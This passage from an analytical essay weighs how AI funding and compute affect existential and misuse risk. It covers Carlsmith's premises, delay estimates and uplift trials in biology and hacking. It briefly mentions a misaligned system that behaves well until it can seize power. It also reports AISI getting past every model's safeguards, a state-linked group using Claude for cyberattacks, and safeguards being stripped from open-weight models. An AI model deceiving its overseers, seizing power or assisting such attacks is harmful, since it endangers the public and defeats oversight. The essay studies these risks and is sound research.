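Profit is one of seven motives that Carlsmith lists for deploying a system that might be dangerous. The others are power (for a person, company or country), solving social problems, prestige, the excitement of scientific discovery, keeping up with a competitor, and stopping somebody else from deploying first. Governments and universities can have any of these motives, as can companies.

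States have military and political reasons to want advanced AI, and some people believe that the first country to develop AGI could dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb with public money and had no customers. However, the recommendation does not commit any money, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. These motives are enough for the second premise to pass the test, but they don't show that a state would replace everything investors now spend.

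Profit can also discourage dangerous deployment. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed the cat, so its maker has a commercial reason to get its objectives right. Carlsmith includes lost sales, lawsuits and regulation among the reasons a company might hold a system back. A patron who sells nothing doesn't have to worry about lost sales. Removing profit could therefore make the third and fourth premises more likely, because dangerous systems would be more attractive to deploy and fewer people would hold them back. But the pressure to protect sales only applies to faults a customer would notice, and a system that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power could still sell.

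### How much the incentive premise matters

Suppose poor returns somehow reduced the probability of the second premise from 80% to 60%. The 60% is invented for illustration, and the other probabilities stay the same:

$$0.65 \times 0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 3.9\%$$

The total falls by a quarter, as the premise did. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

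Multiplication can also exaggerate the effect. If the second premise had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, implying that there was no risk without strong incentives. Carlsmith does not believe this, and he calls the six-premise total a lower bound, partly because people might build and deploy such systems out of scientific curiosity.

His appendix makes it possible to estimate roughly what he thinks would be left. There he leaves out the incentive premise and lowers the probability of the third from 40% to 35%, because dangerous systems are less likely to look attractive when nobody has a strong reason to build them. If 35% is an average over the cases with and without strong incentives, then

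$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times x = 35\%, \quad \text{so } x = 15\%$$

where *x* is the probability of the third premise without strong incentives. The appendix gives 20% for everything that has to go wrong afterwards. With the original 65% for the first premise, the risk without strong incentives comes to about 2% (0.65 × 0.15 × 0.20). Rounded guesses cannot support much precision, but on these figures even the complete absence of strong incentives would remove only a little more than half of the risk.

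### Why the deadline matters

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He says the main arguments do not require APS systems to arrive by any particular date. But a claim with a deadline can become false just because something arrives late, and a delay is more likely to make it false when the deadline is near.

If a funding cut delays everything by *d* years, then whatever would have existed by the year *T* − *d* now exists by the year *T*:

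$$P(\text{by } T \text{, with the delay}) = P(\text{by } T - d \text{, without it})$$

The delay therefore removes only the probability that the system would have arrived in the last *d* years before the deadline. For illustration, Carlsmith's 65% can be treated as a constant chance of about 2.4% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2070. A three-year delay then affects the first premise as follows.

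| Deadline | Without a delay | With a three-year delay | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 74% |
| End of 2070 | 65.0% | 62.4% | 4% |

The probability from the full argument, dated 2070, drops only from 5.1% to 4.9%. People who expect APS systems sooner would use very different numbers, but the pattern holds for anyone who thinks these systems are more likely to arrive in 2028–2030 than in 2068–2070.

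A permanent slowdown would reduce the probability of the first premise more than a delay would. If research ran at half speed until 2070, 44 years would produce only 22 years' worth of progress, and the probability would fall to about 41%. When the deadline is distant, losing funding for a few years matters much less than whether it eventually returns.

Near-term claims often depend explicitly on spending. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that better AI requires exponential growth in investment and in the research workforce, and that this growth will probably run into bottlenecks around 2030. It concludes that we will probably either have AGI by about then or see progress slow significantly. On this reasoning, a financing crash in 2027 could bring the slowdown forward.

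Forecast dates for AGI change considerably even without a crash. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), AI Futures Project researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their forecasts later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) give a median date of 2047 for AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. A three-year delay would move that date to 2050, still twenty years before Carlsmith's deadline.

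If dangerous AI arrives in 2033 instead of 2030, a claim that it would arrive by 2030 was wrong, but the danger is the same unless people used the three years well. Eli Lifland made a related objection to Carlsmith's framing in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He complained that it is about avoiding a catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. We can leave timing out by asking how likely a catastrophe would be if APS systems did become feasible. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, the other five premises multiply to about 7.9%, and a delay does not change that figure unless it changes the probability of one of those premises.

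### Sorting the four threat models

The same four requirements can be used to sort arguments about misuse, a single misaligned system, racing and gradual disempowerment. Wide use and developer profit are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. An argument that requires wide use could still hold after a developer went bankrupt if people kept running its open-weight models, and a developer might earn a large profit from one military contract while hardly anyone else used its models.

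Another mistake is to treat expected profit as realised profit. The premise "developers will go on training" requires only that investors expect a profit. If they fund a dangerous system in 2027 and find out in 2029 that it will never make a profit, the system will still have existed for two years. Carlsmith allows for this when he writes that deployment may bring, or only appear to bring, profit or strategic advantage.

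*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also separates what a system does from the conditions around it. One tier covers the deployment of dangerous misaligned AI, including unintended deployment. Another, "hazardous social conditions", covers unsafe development races and the economic displacement of humans. The table below adds the economic conditions each threat model requires. A "yes" under continued spending leaves open whether less spending would reduce the danger, since it might also change who builds AI and how carefully.

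| Threat model | Trained system | Wide use | Reward for being first | Continued spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, within an attacker's reach | No | No | Only if existing models are not capable enough |
| Single misaligned system | Yes, a very capable one | No, internal use could be enough | No, though it could encourage haste | Yes, until such a system exists |
| Racing | No, the prospect of one is enough | No | Yes, whether commercial, military or political | Yes, by at least two rivals |
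| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, good enough to replace people in most roles | Yes | No, but adopters must gain from using AI | Yes, to run the models, and to improve them if they cannot yet replace people |

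## Estimating how far a funding cut delays capability

A funding cut delays an AI developer's future capabilities but does not make its existing models worse. After a while the developer has less compute, so it runs fewer experiments, finds better methods more slowly and uses less compute to train its next models. The length of the delay depends on how long each of these steps takes and on how much AI progress depends on compute.

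### From lost funding to less compute

Large data centres take years to build, so the compute a developer can use next year depends mostly on decisions that it and its suppliers have already made. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using it, for different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
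| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If investors stopped financing new data centres at the start of 2027, those started in 2025 and 2026 could still open over the next two years. Developers' compute might therefore keep growing through 2027 and level off only in 2028. A recovery would also lag, because a developer that raised new money in 2029 might wait until 2031 for a new data centre.

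Long contracts also delay the effect of a funding cut. In September, Anthropic had about twice the cash and credit it needed to meet its commitments for the next year, so it could keep using its contracted chips for some time after investors lost interest. But contracts don't guarantee delivery, since a data-centre company that can't refinance its debts may leave a building unfinished.

A crash could also make compute cheaper. Suppose a developer's budget falls by 40%, but so many other firms give up chips that the price of renting compute falls by 25%. The developer can still rent 80% as much compute as before (0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80).

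A developer that loses funding can also avoid delaying its next model by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but that leading developers could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. They have plenty of room to do this because final training runs use a minority of research compute. Progress would slow later, when the developer lacks the better methods that the skipped experiments would have produced.

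Even without a crash, compute will probably grow more slowly than it has recently. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. So some of the slowdown that people might blame on a 2027 crash would have happened anyway.

### Why progress might follow compute

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The compute developers used for research and training also grew exponentially over those years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the two growth rates are proportional,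 so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

They begin with the assumption that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute:

$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

Here *C* is the number of calculations used in training, and *A* measures how good the training methods are. If *A* doubles, a developer gets the same model from half as many calculations. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, the paper infers that *F* is a power law, which means that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, γ. Writing *g* for growth rates,

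$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

The next assumption is about where better methods come from. In the paper, the growth rate of *A* depends on the compute used for experiments, *E*, and on how good the methods already are:

$$g_A = k\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

More experiments speed up progress, and the exponent λ determines how much. The denominator represents ideas getting harder to find, since a developer that has already made the easy improvements needs more experiments to make the next one. The number *k* is a constant.

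Suppose *E* grows at a steady rate. If *A* grows slowly, the top of the fraction pulls ahead of the bottom and progress speeds up. If *A* grows quickly, the bottom pulls ahead and progress slows down. Progress therefore settles at the rate where top and bottom grow equally fast, so that λ*g*<sub>E</sub> = β*g*<sub>A</sub>, or

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate *g*, then

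$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Everything in front of *g* is constant, so time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The paper's appendix uses about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, the time horizon grows at about 0.9 times the rate of compute, and nearly half of that growth comes from better methods. But in this model, developers find better methods by running experiments, which also require compute. A developer that stops increasing its compute therefore loses both sources of growth, although progress in methods takes a while to slow down.

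To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in methods. They used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks. If the power law holds, each family should form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the two lines should have the same slope.

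A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the 30 data points when each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. Adjusting for the larger Llama models, which had too little training data for their size, raised this to 95%. The points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the line flattens somewhat at the top, and the paper does not treat evidence from two model families as decisive.

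The check also tests only the link between training compute and the time horizon, not the more doubtful assumption that experiment compute determines how fast methods improve. The paper's main model leaves out researchers. When the appendix adds human researchers, whose number at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Because the model leaves out researchers, it also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a process starts, so the model applies only while AI cannot yet replace compute with its own research work.

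### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in 2025. OpenAI expected its compute to grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, it would reach that horizon seven years later than on the old trend.

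Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before compute growth slows. If the line in the Llama and Qwen data does flatten, the delays are longer, and even a one-week time horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two. OpenAI's spending still rises every year on this path, so it does not represent a crash.

A simple example shows the size of the effect. Going from tasks of 16 hours (two working days) to tasks of 167 hours (about a working month) takes

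$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

At seven months per doubling, that takes about 24 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is about 47 months. If time horizon growth falls by only 45%, as in the version with researchers, the total is about 43 months.

The seven-month doubling time is now out of date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

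| Doubling time | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 27 months |

On the faster trend, the same slowdown in compute delays AI's ability to complete a task of one working month by a little over one year instead of two. But the formula may not apply as well to this trend. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that progress may have become less dependent on growing compute, or that developers may have got a temporary boost by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. According to the post, they probably cannot continue that scaling for much more than another year.

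### What a sudden cut would do

Halving the growth rate of compute is different from halving compute. If a developer's compute had been growing fourfold a year, halving the growth rate means that it grows twofold a year (because √4 = 2), so the developer still has more every year. In a severe crash, compute could fall and stay down. Whitfill and colleagues' formula does not suit that case, because a negative growth rate makes the time horizon shrink, even though existing models would keep their capabilities.

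After a cut in spending, a developer still has its best model, can keep training it, and can use it to help with research. A 2026 estimate of the effect of a tenfold cut in research compute accounts for this by treating effective compute as a stock that each year's training adds to. Better methods make only new training more productive.

The estimate uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the simulation starts from METR's time horizon trend, then adjusts for slower growth in compute and for AI taking over first coding and later the choice of experiments. The 2026 estimate assumes that a developer cuts final training runs, experiments and automated researchers by the same proportion. In the median simulation, progress is then about six times slower, with an 80%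 interval of 3.5 to 8.

The overall slowdown is less than tenfold because the developer keeps improving its methods after the cut. Progress slows tenfold at first, because each month's training adds only a tenth as much, then partly recovers as better methods gradually make training more productive.

Suppose progress settles at *N* times slower than before. Training adds *N* times less effective compute, using ten times fewer calculations, so at any given level of capability the developer's methods must be 10/*N* times better than they would have been without the cut. But better methods are harder to improve further, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. If the cut also reduces research effort by a factor *r*, then

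$$N = r \times \left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \quad \text{so } N = \left(r \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

For example, if *r* is 3.6 and β is 1, *N* is √36 = 6. If ideas barely get harder to find (β near zero), *N* is close to 3.6, which reflects only the loss of research effort. If they get harder to find very rapidly, *N* approaches 10.

Few funding cuts would be as large as tenfold, which would reduce OpenAI's computing budget from $50 billion to $5 billion. If smaller cuts followed the same pattern, losing half of research compute would slow progress by a factor of about 1.7 (range 1.5 to 1.9).

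These factors compare a cut with compute that stays at its old level. A step that would take one year at the old level takes about six years after a tenfold cut. If compute had kept growing, the step might have taken less than a year, so the full delay would be longer than five years. The estimate may also be too low because developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which is much slower with a tenth of the chips.

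The slowdown would be nearer fivefold, however, if the cut came two years before AI could do all of a developer's coding, when human researchers still matter more. The underlying simulation also recently produced a large forecasting error. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up below 4%. They have not settled on an explanation, so it is unclear whether correcting the model would make compute more or less important.

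### Evidence that money matters less

Figures published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggest that AI progress is less expensive than many people had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

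Capabilities can also rise without any improvement in the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. The difference came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning.

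Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the same training compute became about 3.5 times more effective each year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate a gain of about sixfold a year. If such rates continued after a funding cut, a developer left with a tenth of its training compute could match its earlier training runs after 22 months at 3.5-fold a year, or 15 months at sixfold.

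But these rates come from years in which compute was growing, and some methods work much better at larger scale, so the rates may overstate progress at fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much compute as in 2025. With its 2025 methods, the company would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as it used in 2026 to match that model. At the 2025 scale, the new methods give only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the bias is small if companies measure progress every few months. A developer forced back to a tenth of its old scale, however, might also lose some of the benefit of methods it already has.

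Research can be expensive even when final training runs are cheap. Most research compute goes to work other than final runs, as Denain and Wu found, and that work produces the improvements that make training cheaper. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures give good reason to doubt that a cut would delay capability mainly by making final runs smaller, but they do not show that methods would keep improving at the same rate with far fewer experiments.

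Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is more of a challenge to Whitfill and colleagues' model. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

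The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

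Anthropic's acceleration may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread that began in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. The likely cause then was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also links the 2024 acceleration to these models. Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later, in which case its acceleration is weak evidence on whether AI can replace research spending.

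Even if AI does much of the research, it needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI doubles the effective labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.5 times faster. Making it twice as fast requires doubling compute too. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

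The formula suggests that a funding cut would still slow research, even at a company where AI does most of the work. Halving research compute alone would slow software progress by about 27%, and the company would also have fewer chips to run its automated researchers.

OpenAI's data do not settle how much AI progress depends on money. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text, taken on a sample of the company's own code, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on tests of what finished models can do did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

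If AI-driven research is speeding up as much as METR thinks, a crash may come too late to delay capability much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns have yet appeared that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Since data centres take a year or more to build, a crash early in 2027 would remove little compute before such AI arrived. This construction time hardly matters for someone who expects such AI in the 2040s.

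### Delay and prevention

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute stops growing for two years and then resumes its old growth rate, the pause permanently delays later milestones by about two years. If returning investors pay for enough new chips to bring compute back to its old path, most of the delay disappears, because the quality of methods in the model eventually depends on how much compute is available for experiments.

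Progress would continue even if compute never grew again. Under the equation for methods, *A* rises by the same amount every year if *E* is fixed and β equals 1. If methods became twice as good in the first year, they would be three times as good after two years and eight times as good after seven, compared with three years to become eight times as good if they kept doubling. A shortage of funding would prevent dangerous AI altogether only if a developer with a fixed budget ran into a limit that better methods could not overcome.

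Delay therefore reduces the probability of a catastrophe only if people use the time to make AI safer. Suppose the first system capable of taking over has a 20% probability of causing a catastrophe with today's safety methods, and each year of serious safety research reduces that probability by a tenth. After a three-year delay, the probability is 14.6% (0.20 × 0.9³). If the funding cut also stops safety research, the probability is still 20%, and people gain only three more years before the danger arrives.

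A delay caused by a funding cut ends when somebody is willing to pay for more chips, whether or not safety research has caught up. Some AI developers are considering delays that would end only when it had. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each company limit how capable its models may become, and not go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing, though he thinks that limits based on text prediction alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

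## Testing misuse by people with capable models

The argument that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe has three premises:

1. There is a model capable of helping with a very destructive attack.
2. Somebody who wants to carry out such an attack can use it.
3. The model removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.

None of these requires the developer to make a profit. Somebody had to pay to train the model, but further spending matters only if existing models are not capable enough. The argument's dependence on money therefore varies with how much existing models already help and who can access them.

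### Trials with novices in biology

The largest laboratory trial so far found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

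Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed more useful for some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked at a higher rate. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.6.

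So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and superforecasters had expected far more people to finish, 12% without AI and 27% with it. Part of the difficulty was that the models often got genetic sequences wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it.

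AI makes a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI. The participants knew which group they were in, and a few found test questions online, but these flaws probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

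The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a similar advantage in planning. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Their success rate was higher by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written feasible instructions, that group's odds would be 0.25 (20 to 80). Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

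Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies. Their success alone does not show that they needed AI, since more than half of the internet-only group in Hong and colleagues' study grew cells.

Trials with novices may also miss the people who would gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. All three studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These precautions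 do not show that the models could provide such help.

### Trials and incidents in hacking

A hacking trial produced results much like those from the biology laboratory. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 people, half of them with AI, to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, and almost no one completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. It helped novices most at the beginning, possibly by giving them enough basic knowledge and motivation to continue.

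That trial ended in January 2026, and AI has become much better at hacking since then. AISI reports that two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. In October, Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

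Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real attacks, according to security analyses by AI companies that Bengio and colleagues cite. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes invented login details. Anthropic closed the accounts once it noticed, which it could not have done if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

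Espionage of this kind is far from catastrophic. An attack that disabled hospitals and water supplies across several countries would be closer. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in a letter that organisations running such services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products, but they would also have to deal with the attacks.

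### Materials, skill and organisation

A common objection is that practical obstacles, rather than a lack of information, have stopped people from making biological weapons. An attacker also has to get materials, equip a laboratory, learn manual skills, and keep a group working together in secret. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the early 1990s, and its biological attacks still failed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this objection, because about 94% of participants did not complete the central tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials.

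Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a workable plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory, and a 10% chance of organising the attack without getting caught. The overall chance of success is

$$0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.1\%$$

If a model raises the first of these chances to 80%, the total rises to 0.4%. Even a perfect plan would raise the total only to 0.5%, because the laboratory work and the organisation would be as hard as before.

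But 0.4% is still four times the original risk, and it applies to every attempt. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to 33%. The number of people who would seriously attempt mass murder by disease therefore matters as much as the difficulty of each step, and nobody knows that number. Forecasters seem to think other obstacles would partly reduce the effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

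The objection is also weaker for some attackers than for others. A hacker needs no biological materials and can try again after a failure. A state weapons programme already has laboratories and staff, so advice may be what it lacks. AI may also start to help with the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems in which language models plan and carry out experiments on their own.

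No model has yet been shown to enable a novice to make a bioweapon. The argument for catastrophic risk from bioweapons still seems to need better models, better laboratory automation or a skilled attacker, and money matters for the first two. Existing models are already quite useful for hacking, so the argument about hacking depends less on future spending.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

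An attacker can use a commercial model if its safeguards fail. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although doing so took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses. But the developer of a commercial model can improve its safeguards, ban a user, or withdraw the model. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw their copies.

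The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a good measure of how soon a capability becomes available to anyone. Epoch AI calculates that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its combined index of capabilities. In hacking, they were six to seven months behind as of October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI estimates the hacking gap at four to seven months, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the gap used to be six to ten months.

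Open-weight models may be further behind closed models than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A developer may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. All these estimates also leave out the stronger closed models that the leading developers have not released.

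Even a lag of ten months is short compared with the time it takes to run and publish a trial. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, one of the strongest models in both the laboratory trial and the hacking trial, scores 150.0. The difference is well within the margin of error, and a general index may not reflect skill in biology. Still, anybody can now download a model with roughly the same general ability as those used in the trials, and a collapse in funding would not change that.

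Attackers may not need a data centre to run such a model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

Each new release also changes the standard by which developers judge the next one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Reflection's new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to give a statistically significant result. It makes sense to ask how much a release would add to the existing risk, but small additions accumulate. If each of ten successive releases helps attackers 10% more than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as helpful as the model that preceded the first (1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.6).

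### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A group that cannot get a suitable model might eventually train one. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls as methods improve, even when the cost of the most advanced models is rising. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

| Yearly fall in compute required | Time for a hundredfold fall |
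|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| Twofold | 6.6 years |

The first two rates are close to published estimates of algorithmic progress. The third is hypothetical and shows what might happen if a funding cut slowed research. After a hundredfold fall, a training run that needed $200 million of compute would need $2 million, which many universities and some criminal groups could afford. A crash that slowed research to the third rate would delay that point by years.

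The calculation assumes that outsiders learn the better methods. If leading developers keep them secret, costs fall more slowly for everyone else. The $2 million also covers only computing time, and a group would still need suitable data and people who know how to train a model.

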